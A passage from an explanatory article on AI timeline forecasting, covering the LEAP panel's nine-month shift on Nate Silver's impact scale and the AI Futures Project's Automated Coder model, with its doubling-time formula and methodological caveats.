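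Kokotajlo had published newer forecasts by then. The "2027" in Voss's account is doubtful too, since it may come from the scenario's title. Kokotajlo's co-author Eli Lifland gave 2030 as his own median for a superhuman AI programmer, an earlier milestone than AGI. An aggregator should record each forecast's date and the exact event it describes, and use only each person's latest forecast.

### How panels and modellers update

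LEAP is a useful comparison because it asked the same people the same question twice. In summer 2025 and again in April and May 2026, its members rated AI's importance by 2040 on the forecaster Nate Silver's ten-level scale, which puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. The Forecasting Research Institute reports the average answers of those who took part both times.

| Group | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
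|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The experts moved by a fifth of a level in nine months, despite much new evidence about AI. The superforecasters moved almost twice as far, and the gap between the two groups fell from 0.36 to 0.17. The comparison uses the same people, so the changes can't come from new members with different opinions.

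Among the 264 experts and superforecasters, 74% stayed within one level of their first answer, 15% rose by more than a level and 11% fell by more than a level. Only 58% of those who moved by more than a level (15%/26%) moved up. A newspaper could have accurately reported that an expert had sharply raised or lowered their expectations of AI, but readers could not have told from either story how little the average had changed.

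The choice of statistic also affects how large the shift appears. The share of experts who thought level 8 was most likely rose from 38% to 53%, which seems much larger than a rise of 0.20, though both figures describe the same answers. A small change in someone's probabilities can switch which level they consider most likely, so the average is the better guide to how far the panel moved.

LEAP's average is also a rough guide to how much one scientist's reversal should count. If nine months of public news moved the average expert by a fifth of a level, one person's reaction to part of that news should move an aggregate forecast by much less. A larger change would be justified only if the scientist had private information or an argument that the panel had missed.

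The AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's forecasting group, publishes its model and assumptions, so when it updates a forecast, readers can see which assumption changed. In its second-quarter 2026 update, the group moved its dates slightly earlier. One of the events it forecasts is the "Automated Coder", an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather dismiss its human programmers than stop using AI for coding.

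One of the group's methods starts with how much AI speeds up programmers. If the speed-up is U, the method assumes that U − 1 doubles every D months, and calculates the wait as

D × log₂((target U − 1)/(present U − 1)).

Kokotajlo's median estimates were a present speed-up of 2, a target of 20 and a doubling time of five months. These give a wait of 5 × log₂(19), or about 21 months. A doubling time of 3.6 months, closer to what surveys of Anthropic's staff suggested, would shorten it to 15 months. A present speed-up of only 1.04, which Kokotajlo considers roughly the lowest plausible value, would lengthen it to 44 months. Readers who disagree with the forecast can say which number they dispute, which they can't do when a scientist just tells an interviewer that AGI now seems closer.

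The group also compares events with *AI 2027* and estimates that AI has progressed at about 70% to 90% of the scenario's speed. Kokotajlo calculates that the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027 if progress continued at 75% of the scenario's speed, or in early 2028 at 60%. Because the prediction is detailed, the group can use each new result to check whether the scenario was too fast or too slow, and move the forecast in either direction.

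Published models still need careful reading. In the same update, the group decided that its forecasts would assume AI companies move as fast as is technically feasible, with no government intervention to slow them down. Someone comparing the new dates with older ones could mistake the effect of this new assumption for a change of mind.

Kokotajlo also became more confident because three methods gave him almost the same date. They were based on how much AI speeds up programmers, the length of tasks AI can complete, and AI companies' revenue. He described the results as independent, but he had chosen the assumptions for all three, and the group acknowledges that its members may have unconsciously picked values that fit their existing views. The agreement is some evidence that his opinions are consistent, but it is much weaker evidence for the date than agreement between three people who had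 worked separately.
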